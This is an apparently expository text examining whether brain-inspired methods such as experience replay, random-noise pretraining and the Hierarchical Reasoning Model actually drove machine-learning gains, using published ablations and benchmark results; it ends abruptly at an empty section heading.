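Animals can also use a memory of a single event to decide what to do, whereas DQN uses its buffer only for training. Programs with episodic control copy this ability by storing situations with the best total reward that followed each action. They estimate the value of a new situation by averaging the values of the most similar stored ones. A theoretical analysis from 2007 had predicted that this would be especially useful when an animal has little experience of its surroundings. Hassabis and colleagues report that the programs outperformed deep reinforcement learning networks,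 particularly early in training. This is better evidence that the brain is a useful guide than a similarity people noticed later, because the prediction specified when the benefit should appear. However, the prediction came from an analysis of the learning problem and did not depend on the details of hippocampal cells.

Brains do not store exact copies of what the eyes saw, but most artificial systems that learn a series of tasks store some of the original inputs, such as photographs, and mix them with new ones. Generative replay instead trains a network to produce imitations of old examples. In 2020 Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias introduced a variant called brain-inspired replay, in which the network generates its own internal representations instead of whole images. It worked on sets of photographs too complex for ordinary generative replay and achieved the best results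 at the time among methods that stored no data. This step towards the brain improved performance, but the improvement can also be explained without reference to the brain, since a compact summary of an image is easier to generate than all its pixels. Storing some of the original data is simpler where developers are allowed to keep it.

Hayes and colleagues list other features of biological replay that deep learning had mostly left out by 2021.

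| Replay in the brain | Suggested benefit | Deep learning in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Often covers only part of an experience | Combining pieces of different memories | Not explored |
| Follows the order of events | More ways to combine memories | Largely ignored |
| Differs between dreaming (REM) sleep and other sleep | Different ways of reorganising memories | No counterpart to replay in REM sleep |
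| Differs for new and familiar inputs | More weight for what is new | Mostly the same for both |

Some researchers suggest that adding more features of biological replay could improve artificial networks. These features are a useful source of experiments, but the benefits listed for them are hypotheses about brains. Prioritised replay shows that changing what a network replays can help. Someone who adds partial replay still has to find out which parts to replay and how often, because the recordings from rats don't show this.

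Engineers have also kept improving replay without drawing on neuroscience. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a selection step based on the target network, a component with no obvious counterpart in the hippocampus. The step improved DQN in every game in a set of simplified Atari games, whether the agent used uniform replay, prioritised replay or a newer scheme called ReaPER.

### Agents without a buffer

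Running many copies of a game at once can keep similar experiences from dominating training without a buffer. DeepMind's A3C agent, introduced in 2016, works this way. The copies are usually at different points in the game, so the agent can learn from varied experiences as they happen, without storing them. A3C surpassed the best earlier Atari results in half the training time and without a graphics processor. Mixing experiences therefore accounts for much of the value of replay, and parallel games can do this too, but they don't let the agent reuse data. The 2016 agent that favoured rewarding experiences was built on A3C, with a buffer added to make learning more efficient and stable.

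According to Parr, the most popular method in deep reinforcement learning in autumn 2025 was PPO, which makes a few passes over a batch of recent experiences and then discards them. In 1992, Lin found a reason to discard old experiences when he compared Q-learning with an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well the current way of acting will turn out. His actor-critic agents were much more sensitive than his Q-learning agents to replaying old actions, which no longer show how well the current behaviour works. PPO is also an actor-critic method. Whether an agent should keep a large store of old experiences therefore depends heavily on its learning rule, and comparing the agent to the hippocampus doesn't help us choose that rule.

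The effect of buffer size also depends on the algorithm. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* found that a larger buffer substantially improved some agents and left others unaffected. The agents that improved did so mainly because they calculated their targets from several successive rewards instead of one.

Language models benefit from a simpler form of replay. Continuing to train a finished model on new text risks making it worse at what it learned earlier, and a common remedy is to mix in some of the old text. Adam Ibrahim and others showed in 2024 that mixing in old text and changing the learning rate could match the results of training a new model from scratch on all the data. This is the same remedy as in the two-weight example, where alternating the inputs preserved both answers. It doesn't require a fast learner or anything like sleep, because the developer can keep the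 old files.

### The four questions

The first evidence of hippocampal replay appeared in 1989, two years before Lin published his experience replay method, but nothing in his papers suggests that he used that evidence. DeepMind's researchers adopted the method long after the 1995 theory was published, and at least two of them knew that theory well.

It is hard to identify a design choice that was made because of evidence about the brain. Lin's work already included storing experiences and replaying them, even backwards. DeepMind's random sampling fits the theory's emphasis on mixing memories, but the 2013 paper gave a statistical reason for it, which is that it breaks up the correlations between consecutive examples. If the biology made a difference, it probably did so by giving some of the researchers more confidence in an existing technique.

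Someone who knew only the 1995 theory could have predicted with reasonable confidence that a network learning from a stream of similar experiences would benefit from storing them and training on a mix. The Atari ablation supports this prediction. Because the prediction relies on a mechanism that brains and networks plausibly share, the brain analogy gives better evidence for replay than for dropout. Methods that copy hippocampal replay more closely have had mixed results, and the successful ones changed what the agent replayed in ways that also have an engineering explanation.

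Replay still helps Q-learning agents, especially when new experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot. Agents that can generate plenty of new experience often don't use it. Mixing old data with new is still useful for language models, but it bears very little resemblance to replay in the hippocampus.

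## Pretraining on random noise, modelled on activity before birth

Pretraining on random noise means training a neural network on meaningless inputs with random labels before it sees any real data. In *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024) took the idea from the developing brain, where neurons fire spontaneously before the senses start to work. Because the researchers give this finding as their starting point, noise pretraining is a better test than dropout, attention or experience replay of whether brain findings lead engineers to useful methods. The origins of dropout and attention are disputed, and Lin worked out experience replay without drawing on research on the hippocampus.

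### Neural activity before the senses work

Before an animal can see, bursts of activity called retinal waves spread from cell to cell across its retina. Lucia Galli and Lamberto Maffei reported spontaneous firing in the retinas of fetal rats in 1988, and others have since found spontaneous activity in the developing auditory system. The parts of the nervous system that control movement are also active early, and chick embryos move even without sensory input.

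This activity helps wire the brain. Cheon and colleagues cite evidence that it prunes connections and adjusts synapses, and that disrupting it can cause lasting deficits. According to *ReWaRD* (2023), a study that pretrained networks on simulated waves, retinal waves contribute to the pathways from the eye to the visual cortex. The waves vary in shape, size and speed. In young mice, some sweep across the retina much as the scene will when the animal moves around with its eyes open, which prepares the visual system to detect motion. The waves can therefore carry information about the world before the animal has seen it.

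### Sending errors back through random connections

The brain has no obvious way of making the exact copy of the forward weights that backpropagation needs, which researchers call the weight transport problem. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, proposed a learning rule called feedback alignment, which doesn't need the copy. The two rules differ in one term:

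Backpropagation: δₗ = (Wₗᵀδₗ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(oₗ)

Feedback alignment: δₗ = (Bₗδₗ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(oₗ)

Here δₗ is the error signal for layer l, oₗ holds the sums that enter its units, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Wₗᵀ is the transpose of the forward weights (the same weights used in reverse), and Bₗ is a fixed set of random numbers.

Random feedback can teach a network, although this seems odd. In a small example, a single input of 1 feeds one hidden unit, which feeds one output with a target of 1. The network has no activation function, the step size is 0.25, and the feedback connection is fixed at 1.

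| Updates so far | Weight into hidden unit | Weight out of hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

At the start, the output is too low and the outgoing weight is negative, so backpropagation would reduce the hidden unit's activity. Feedback alignment wrongly increases it. But the larger activity also makes the outgoing weight increase faster, and after two updates that weight has the same sign as the feedback connection, so the feedback is roughly right from then on. If the feedback connection were −1, both weights would eventually become negative and the output would still approach 1.

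The network thus has to learn to use its feedback while learning the task. This takes a lot of data, and feedback alignment does poorly on hard visual tasks. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, trained the feedback weights too and came close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet. One of their two methods uses noisy firing to align the feedback weights with the forward ones, so noise had already proved useful for this problem.

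### Training on noise first

Cheon and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to use its feedback before it received any data. In each step, their program fills an image with independent random numbers from a normal distribution and picks one of ten labels at random. It then trains the network with feedback alignment as if the label were correct. It does this for 500,000 images, using each image-label pair only once.

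The loss falls even though the labels have nothing to do with the images, because the network can stop favouring some labels over others. The standard loss for classification is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the label. With ten equally likely labels, the average loss is lowest, at ln 10 or about 2.30, when the network gives every label a probability of 10%.

The forward weights also line up with the feedback weights. Cheon and colleagues measured the angle between the two sets of weights for each hidden unit. It started close to 90 degrees, meaning they were unrelated, and fell significantly during noise training. This is probably because an untrained network favours certain labels and so keeps making the same kind of error, and repeated errors produce alignment, as in the small example. Cheon and colleagues measured the effect but did not derive it mathematically.

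The first test used a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. After noise training, the network learned the digits faster and more accurately than one without noise training, at a speed comparable to backpropagation. If the network learned the digits first, later noise training did not bring the weights any closer to the feedback.

They then trained networks of two to five layers on five sets of images until accuracy stopped improving. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs for the easiest set and two harder ones.

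| Images and layers | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Feedback alignment after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 2 layers | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 2 layers | 54.0% | 50.5% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 52.3% | 39.1% | 50.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), 2 layers | 24.6% | 20.2% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 layers | 24.3% | 8.2% | 13.3% |

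Noise training improved feedback alignment on every dataset and at every depth tested. On CIFAR-10 it closed more than 85% of the gap to backpropagation at both depths, but for the five-layer network on CIFAR-100 it closed only about a third. Cheon and colleagues gave all three networks in a trial the same starting weights and training settings, which is important for a fair comparison. In most conditions noise training also saved time overall, because the network then needed fewer passes over the real data.

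Cheon and colleagues found that noise training also simplified the weights by lowering their effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns a layer's weights respond to. The networks later showed a smaller gap between training and test error than networks without noise training, and those trained on one collection of digits also did better on another.

All these networks were weak by current standards. Even with backpropagation, they misclassified about 46% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas the convolutional network that Hinton and colleagues used as their baseline for dropout in 2012 misclassified 16.6%.

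### Copying the weights instead

If noise helps by aligning the weights, aligning them another way should help too. An appendix to *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport* describes a network whose forward weights started equal to the transposed feedback weights, without noise pretraining. It learned about as efficiently as with backpropagation.

Cheon, Bae and Paik (2025), in *One-Time Soft Alignment Enables Resilient Learning without Weight Transport*, turned this check into a method. On CIFAR-10, copying the weights once raised the accuracy of feedback alignment from 47.2% to 53.0%, compared with 53.3% for backpropagation. A rough match, in which the weights began at 60 degrees to the feedback, was almost as good at 51.1%. In a network with five convolutional layers, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 65.6%, but backpropagation reached 73.1%.

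This ablation is close to ideal because it removes the part modelled on the embryo and keeps the alignment, and most of the gain in accuracy remains. Training on half a million noise images is a slow way to get a similar result when a programmer can copy the weights in an instant. Because a brain cannot copy weights, noise training is more interesting as a theory of development than as an engineering technique.

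Alignment alone does not determine accuracy either. *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (2023) reports a test in which networks that started with better-aligned weights were no more accurate than others. The starting weights in that test were also scaled down, so their size may matter as well as their direction.

Leading AI systems use backpropagation, in which the feedback always matches the forward weights exactly, so noise training can't improve them by aligning the two. It matters more to their developers whether noise training helps in some other way when a network learns by backpropagation.

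### Noise and overconfidence

*Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) tests this by looking at how confident networks are in their answers. A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of these. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

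The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Bin m contains nₘ of the N answers. Suppose a network gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 60% and gets 50% of them right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

Cheon and Paik trace overconfidence to the random weights that networks start with. These weights give the classes unequal scores before training, and softmax turns those scores into unequal probabilities. If one of ten classes has a score of 2 and the other nine have 0, the first gets a probability of 7.39/16.39, or about 45%, but the network is guessing and is right only 10% of the time. Training on noise with random labels removes this false confidence, because the network can do no better than give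 every class a probability of 10%.

Cheon and Paik trained networks of two to six layers on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using ordinary backpropagation. Without noise training, the networks were usually overconfident, especially when they had many layers and little data. Noise training reduced the calibration error in every condition they tried, and it helped most where overconfidence was worst. Six-layer networks trained on noise and then on 4,000 photographs showed no statistically significant difference between average confidence and accuracy. The noise-trained networks were also more accurate, but this does not explain their better calibration, which remained when Cheon and Paik compared networks at the same accuracy.

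They also showed the trained networks pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Networks pretrained on noise were less confident about these pictures, so a confidence threshold better separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

*Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on April 9, 2026. In its press release, *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, KAIST predicts that the technique will apply to the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models. The paper's preprint gives this prediction much less support than the press release suggests. In the preprint, Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their tasks were simple and their networks small, but say they are confident that the results will carry over to larger models because those also output probabilities. However, noise training helped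 most when data were scarce. Training a language model on trillions of words provides far more opportunity to correct its initial confidence, so the benefit could be much smaller.

### What the biology settled

The biology suggested that a network might benefit from training before it sees data, but did not determine how that training should work. Two of the main design choices differ from what happens in an embryo.

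A retinal wave may start at an unpredictable place and time, but neighbouring cells still fire together. In the noise images, one pixel's value gives no information about the next. Cheon and Paik accept that spontaneous activity can take the form of waves or local synchrony, but argue that it is statistically random as a whole. That may be a reasonable simplification for a theory of calibration, but it leaves out the structure from which a visual system could learn which cells are neighbours, or what motion looks like.

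The random labels have no obvious counterpart before birth either, since nothing assigns each burst of activity in an embryo to one of ten categories. Yet the labels are essential to the effect on confidence, because their randomness makes equal probabilities the best answer. So although biology inspired the noise, much of the effect comes from an ordinary feature of supervised learning.

A simpler method might therefore have the same effect. Setting all the weights and offsets of the final layer to zero gives every class a score of zero and a probability of 10%, without pretraining. Backpropagation can still train such a network, since the first update changes the final weights and later errors can then reach the earlier layers. Cheon and Paik compared noise-trained networks with networks that started from ordinary random weights, so their comparison doesn't show whether pretraining on noise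 is better than setting the final layer to zero.

### Networks trained on retinal waves

Other researchers have copied the waves more faithfully. Ligeralde, Kuang and Yerxa (2023), in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry*, pretrained an image network on recordings of real retinal waves and on simulated ones. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures.

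The pretrained networks then did better at classifying natural images than networks with random weights, although the pretraining had included no natural images. They were especially good at separating objects that appeared at different positions. Waves could plausibly provide this benefit, since a wave is a shape that moves across the retina. But any moving shape could do the same, and a comparison with random weights can't rule that out.

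*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) describes a similar experiment with transformers. The researchers generated 160,000 images with a simulator whose settings, such as wave frequency and firing rate, came from recordings of chick retinas, so biological data did determine the details of the training data. They also varied the number of waves to see how this changed the structure of the trained network. But the experiment is mainly about how visual systems develop, and a network can resemble a newborn's visual system without being more useful to an engineer.

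### Pretraining data with no link to the brain

Engineers have also pretrained networks on artificial data for reasons unrelated to embryos. They have used fractals and other computer-generated patterns for computer vision, and formal grammars, the output of simple programs, and cellular automata for language models. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that repeatedly change state according to a rule about their neighbours. To predict the next state, a model has to work out the rule from the pattern.

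*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) studies what transformers learn from procedural data. It also reviews earlier results, including small but consistent gains on simple reasoning tasks after training on cellular automata. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, found that a first stage of training on data from simple algorithms improved later training on language, code and informal mathematics. The benefit persisted after fine-tuning, and sometimes grew when they kept only certain layers from the first stage.

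In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a transformer first learned to predict cellular automata whose rules were small neural networks, then had normal pretraining on text. It learned faster and predicted new text better than a model without the first stage. The automata were also a better first stage than ordinary web text or a selected set of educational pages, which shows that the gain did not come merely from more training.

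The benefit does not seem to be limited to tiny models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) concludes that an artificial first stage of training still helps at larger scale, but not by giving the model a head start on grammar.

These results weaken the brain-based argument for pretraining on noise. If pretraining on artificial data can help for many different reasons, then the success of a version that resembles prenatal activity is less surprising and gives less evidence that the resemblance matters. Noise and cellular automata may still work in different ways, since an automaton follows a rule that a model can learn and random labels do not. Noise training seems to help by changing the network's starting condition, while rule-based data probably teach it operations that it can reuse.

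### A fair test

To find out whether the likeness to the brain contributes anything, researchers would have to compare several first stages on the same network. For the calibration result, these would be useful:

| First stage | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None, with the final layer set to zero | Whether equal starting probabilities are enough |
| Noise images, with a target of 10% for every class | Whether random labels are necessary |
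| Simulated retinal waves, random labels | Whether the structure of real prenatal activity helps |
| The same waves, with the pixels scrambled | Whether it matters that neighbouring cells fire together |
| Images of cellular automata, random labels | Whether other structured patterns work as well |

All the networks would need the same later data, total computation and effort in choosing settings. A network without a first stage should use the saved computation for more training on real data. The second comparison would probably show little difference, because random labels average 10% per class and so, on average, push the weights in the same direction as a fixed target of 10% for each class.

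The biological argument would be strengthened most if pretraining on real waves worked better than pretraining on either the scrambled waves or the automata. The design in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) is a useful template for language models. It uses grammars, cellular automata, music and protein sequences as alternative first stages before the model trains on language. None of these was chosen because an embryo's brain does something similar, even though music and proteins come from living things.

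### The four questions

The brain finding came decades before the method. Cheon and colleagues open their paper with it, and co-author Paik had already co-written a 2020 study on how retinal waves could shape connections in the visual cortex. The evidence that biology led researchers to the idea is much clearer here than for dropout or attention.

The finding was the basis for training the network before giving it data, but not for the kind of noise, the random labels or the length of the stage. Cheon and colleagues found that alignment hardly depended on the exact distribution of the noise, so matching the noise more closely to recordings from embryos may not affect alignment.

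The networks with and without noise training had matched starting weights, so the noise training did cause the gains. For feedback alignment, though, copying the weights brings a similar gain without noise. To know how much the noise contributes to calibration, researchers would need to compare it with simpler ways of making a network start out unsure.

The gain in accuracy matters little for today's leading systems, because they use backpropagation. It could matter for low-power chips on which moving weights uses a lot of energy, but even there an engineer could copy the weights once at the start. Better calibration would be valuable in almost any system. Cheon and Paik's preprint demonstrates it in networks with at most six layers, trained on at most 32,000 small photographs. This result justifies testing noise training on larger models, but it is only weak evidence that the method would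 work there.

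## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and tests of its parts

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small neural network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising an internal draft of the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* and gave it a slow module and a fast one because areas of the brain work at different speeds. Within a year and a half, other researchers had removed or replaced almost every part of the model. Their experiments are the clearest test so far of whether a system works because of its brain-inspired part.

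### Two modules and an outer loop

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, start from three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than areas that deal with immediate sensation and movement. Brain rhythms differ in speed, from theta waves at 4 to 8 cycles a second to gamma waves at 30 to 100. Feedback connections let the brain refine its representations repeatedly.

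The two modules of the HRM are transformers of identical design. Each keeps a state, which is a set of numbers for every cell of the puzzle. If x is the puzzle, u the fast state and v the slow state, the updates are:

u ← F(u, v, x), at every step

v ← S(v, u), after every T steps

With T = 2 and two such cycles, one pass through the model updates the fast state four times and the slow state twice. The program then reads the answer from the slow state. Wang and colleagues intended the slow module to do abstract planning and the fast one to work out the details.

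An outer loop repeats this pass up to 16 times, starting each time from the states left by the previous pass. During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one after every pass and immediately adjusts the weights. It also learns to estimate when to stop. Wang and colleagues link the stopping mechanism to how people switch between automatic and deliberate thinking, and the training after each pass to brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs.

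"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" also uses the brain to justify its training method. Ordinary backpropagation through a loop stores every intermediate state and carries the error back through all of them, and the brain probably keeps no such record. The HRM instead sends the error back through only the last update of each module, which is called a one-step gradient. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes that the states have settled, meaning further updates would not change them.

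### The puzzles and the headline score

The HRM has 27 million weights. Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 1,000 examples of each of three types of puzzle. The Sudokus were so hard that a good solver program had to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. The mazes had 30 by 30 cells and a shortest path of more than 110 steps. In the third test, ARC-AGI-1, the program sees two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers multiplied the data for this test by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. The HRM attempted 1,000 altered versions of each test grid and submitted its two most common answers.

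The HRM solved 55% of the Sudokus, 74.5% of the mazes and 40.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 score became widely known as 41%. OpenAI's language model o3-mini-high scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1. They credited their model's nearly double score to the hierarchical design together with the stopping mechanism. Because they changed both at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. They also reported that the trained model resembled the mouse cortex in that activity in the slow module varied along more dimensions than activity in the fast one. But they called this evidence correlational and left open whether the hierarchy was necessary.

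### Which parts produced the score

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, soon tested the HRM on hidden tasks that developers cannot train on. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, down from 41% on the public tasks. The drop was on the high side of normal variation, but a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. The HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

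The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept everything else the same. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of the HRM. The two performed equally when the outer loop ran once. The HRM did better with more loops, but its advantage shrank as the number of loops grew further. Even this small advantage may not come from the hierarchy, because the HRM used more computation than the transformer.

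The outer loop mattered much more. Adding a single refinement, by going from one loop to two, raised the score by 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites the same analysis as finding a score of 19% without refinement. That is close to the transformer's 21% in the original paper, which suggests that the loop accounts for most of the near-doubling that Wang and colleagues reported.

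On ARC-AGI-1 the loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but allowed only one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The comparison with deliberate thinking would suggest the opposite, that the benefit comes from spending longer on a new problem. (Extra loops at test time did help the HRM with Sudoku.)

ARC Prize also found that the model depended heavily on training on the tasks it would be tested on. Its training data included the test tasks' example pairs, though not their answers, and an identifier for each grid's task. When ARC Prize removed all the other tasks from training, the model still scored 31%. It could not attempt a task whose identifier was not in its training data. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that they had tried giving the model the example pairs directly, which worked well on larger datasets but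 less well than identifiers on the small ARC set.

Two other groups tested the hierarchy on Sudoku. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The simpler model did as well or slightly better, and its training run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that transformers with a single state performed about as well as the HRM if they refined that state repeatedly. Models that did not refine their answer had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong at the end.

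Rodrigues and Kang also checked whether the slow state does the planning. It held the developing solution in Sudoku, but in mazes the fast state held more of the unfinished path. Replacing the fast state with one from a different maze at the fourth step or later lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, whereas replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step. Training had therefore divided the work differently for different puzzles, although the biological argument gives each module a fixed role.

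### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, kept the outer loop and dropped the biological argument. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network to update both the slow and fast states. She reads the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working notes. This can be checked in Sudoku, where converting the slow state into digits gives a nearly finished grid, while converting the fast state does not. The network needs the notes to keep track of how it reached its answer, and without a separate state for the answer, it would have to store the answer in the notes.

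The TRM updates its notes six times, then updates the answer once, and runs this cycle three times per pass. It sends errors back through the whole last cycle instead of only the last two updates.

| Test | HRM, 27 million weights | TRM, 5 to 7 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

An HRM with a similar depth of computation reached only 61.6% on Sudoku, so extra computation does not explain the Sudoku result. The paper won ARC Prize's first prize for papers in 2025. By then, a system built on the much larger language model Grok-4 had already scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than either model.

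Jolicoeur-Martineau measured the effect of individual choices on Sudoku. The first six changes in the table bring back features of the HRM.

| Change to the TRM | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates | 79.5% | 7.9 |
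| Attention instead of a simpler way of combining cells | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| As few updates per pass as in the HRM | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% | 30.9 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% | 15.5 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% | 9.8 |

The most harmful change was the one-step gradient, which Wang and colleagues had defended as more biologically plausible. It copied a biological limit that computers don't have, and reduced accuracy in return for lower memory use. The mathematical argument for the shortcut is also weak. It assumes that the HRM's states have settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that the model makes only a few updates before that point, and Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the trained model violates the assumption.

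### What an ablation can and cannot show

The losses from the first six changes add up to 77.7 points, but the HRM, which has all six features, is only 32.4 points below the TRM. The effects overlap, so the separate losses don't show how much of the improvement came from each part. An ablation result also holds only for the system tested, and the same part may contribute more, less or nothing in another system.

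Removing the second state lowered the TRM's score by 15.5 points but made no clear difference to the HRM's. The two models learn in different ways, and the HRM scored much lower to begin with, so a weakness elsewhere in the HRM may have hidden the benefit of a second state.

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate networks for the two states, keeping the total number of weights the same. Sharing was better for mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separation was slightly better for Sudoku and for predicting patterns in the Game of Life, and the two were almost equal in arithmetic. They concluded that an explicit hierarchy is unnecessary. But both versions still had two states that changed at different speeds, so the experiment tested the effect of separate weights, not separate timescales. The TRM also keeps the two speeds, updating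 its notes six times for each update of the answer.

Training settings can affect accuracy more than the part being tested. In the same study, the researchers processed 8,192 Game of Life examples either all at once or in four portions before each update of the weights. In theory this should make little difference, but accuracy on unfamiliar cases fell from 63% to 38% with four portions. A comparison between two designs can therefore mislead if the settings suit one of them better. ARC Prize did not tune its transformer, and doing so might have narrowed the five-point gap further.

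Even with these limits, the ablations make it possible to compare the biological arguments for different parts of one system.

| Part of the HRM | Link to the brain | Result of later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and fast modules | Areas of the cortex work at different speeds | An ordinary transformer came within about 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Outer loop | Feedback connections refine representations | Eight loops doubled the score of one |
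| Learned stopping | People switch between automatic and deliberate thinking | Within a few points of always running 16 loops |
| One-step gradient | The brain probably keeps no full record of past activity | Cost the TRM 30.9 points on Sudoku |

Every part had a link to the brain, whether it was essential, nearly irrelevant or harmful. The biological arguments alone could not have shown that the outer loop mattered most. Four parts of one model are a tiny sample, but we would expect this pattern if brain analogies are about as easy to find for features that fail as for features that work.

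### Evidence for several timescales

The strongest result in favour of two speeds comes from language modelling. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, adapted the HRM to predict text and compared it with a model that applies one transformer block repeatedly, each with about 1.2 billion weights. The two-speed model reached a loss of 4.18 (lower is better), while the one-speed model stayed near 7.6 in repeated runs. Han attributes the difference to the hierarchy.

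Other details of the experiment make that doubtful. The two-speed model also had gates that controlled how much of its state each update could replace, which the other model lacked. A one-speed model with 474 million weights reached 6.4, better than the larger versions, so the larger ones may have trained badly. When Han varied how often the slow module ran, the model did best when that module updated at every step, which removes the difference in speed. The benefit may therefore come from the gates or from having two modules.

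A design from November 2026 tests timescales more directly. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced the two states of the TRM with a single state whose 512 channels change at different speeds. Each channel is a running average of the network's outputs:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × latest output

The rate a is 1 for the fastest channel, which keeps only the latest output, and 1/49 for the slowest. After 30 more updates, an output keeps 54% of its original weight in the slowest channel and about 1% in a channel with a rate of 1/7. The program reads the answer only from the slower half of the channels, so the fast channels can influence it only through the slow ones.

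With the same amount of computation and number of weights as the TRM, the new model peaked at 92.1% on hard Sudoku during training, compared with 88.3% for the TRM. By the end of training, the TRM had fallen to 77.3%, while the new model was still at 91.2%. The two models were about equally accurate on mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, the new model reached 50.0%, compared with the TRM's published 44.6%.

### Timescales or regularisation

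Glass and colleagues argue that the TRM needs its slowly changing answer state mainly to prevent overfitting. This claim can be checked against their Sudoku ablations, which are averaged over two runs.

| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |
| All channels at a rate of 1/7 | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| Range of rates, answer read from all channels | 97.1% | 86.9% |
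| Range of rates, answer read from slow channels | 95.6% | 91.2% |

Without averaging, the network overfitted badly. Averaging at a single speed recovered 26.9 of the 36.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit did not require different timescales.

The range of rates added the other 9.3 points, but this figure combines the effect of several timescales with that of the restricted readout, because a network with only one rate has no slower half to read from. When the program read from all the channels, the range of rates added 5 points, which is less than the difference between the two runs (83.4% and 90.5%). The researchers also tried only one uniform rate, and another might have worked better.

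Several timescales probably help this kind of network, though much less than averaging does. The range of rates may help by reducing overfitting, since moving from a single rate to the full design raised test accuracy by 9.3 points but barely changed training accuracy.

Training on the larger set of 3.8 million Sudokus that Wang and colleagues also compiled would help to separate the explanations. If the range of rates only prevents overfitting, its advantage should mostly disappear on that set, as the advantage of dropout does when data are plentiful. If it lets the network carry out a computation that is difficult at a single speed, the advantage should remain.

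Either result would give limited support to the original argument from the brain. Glass and colleagues trace their method to earlier recurrent networks with several timescales, such as the Clockwork RNN of 2014, and use a simple formula to space the rates. In their account, the slow channels assemble the answer and the fast ones serve as working memory. Jolicoeur-Martineau similarly distinguishes an answer from notes, and neither account has a slow planner directing a fast worker.

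### The four questions

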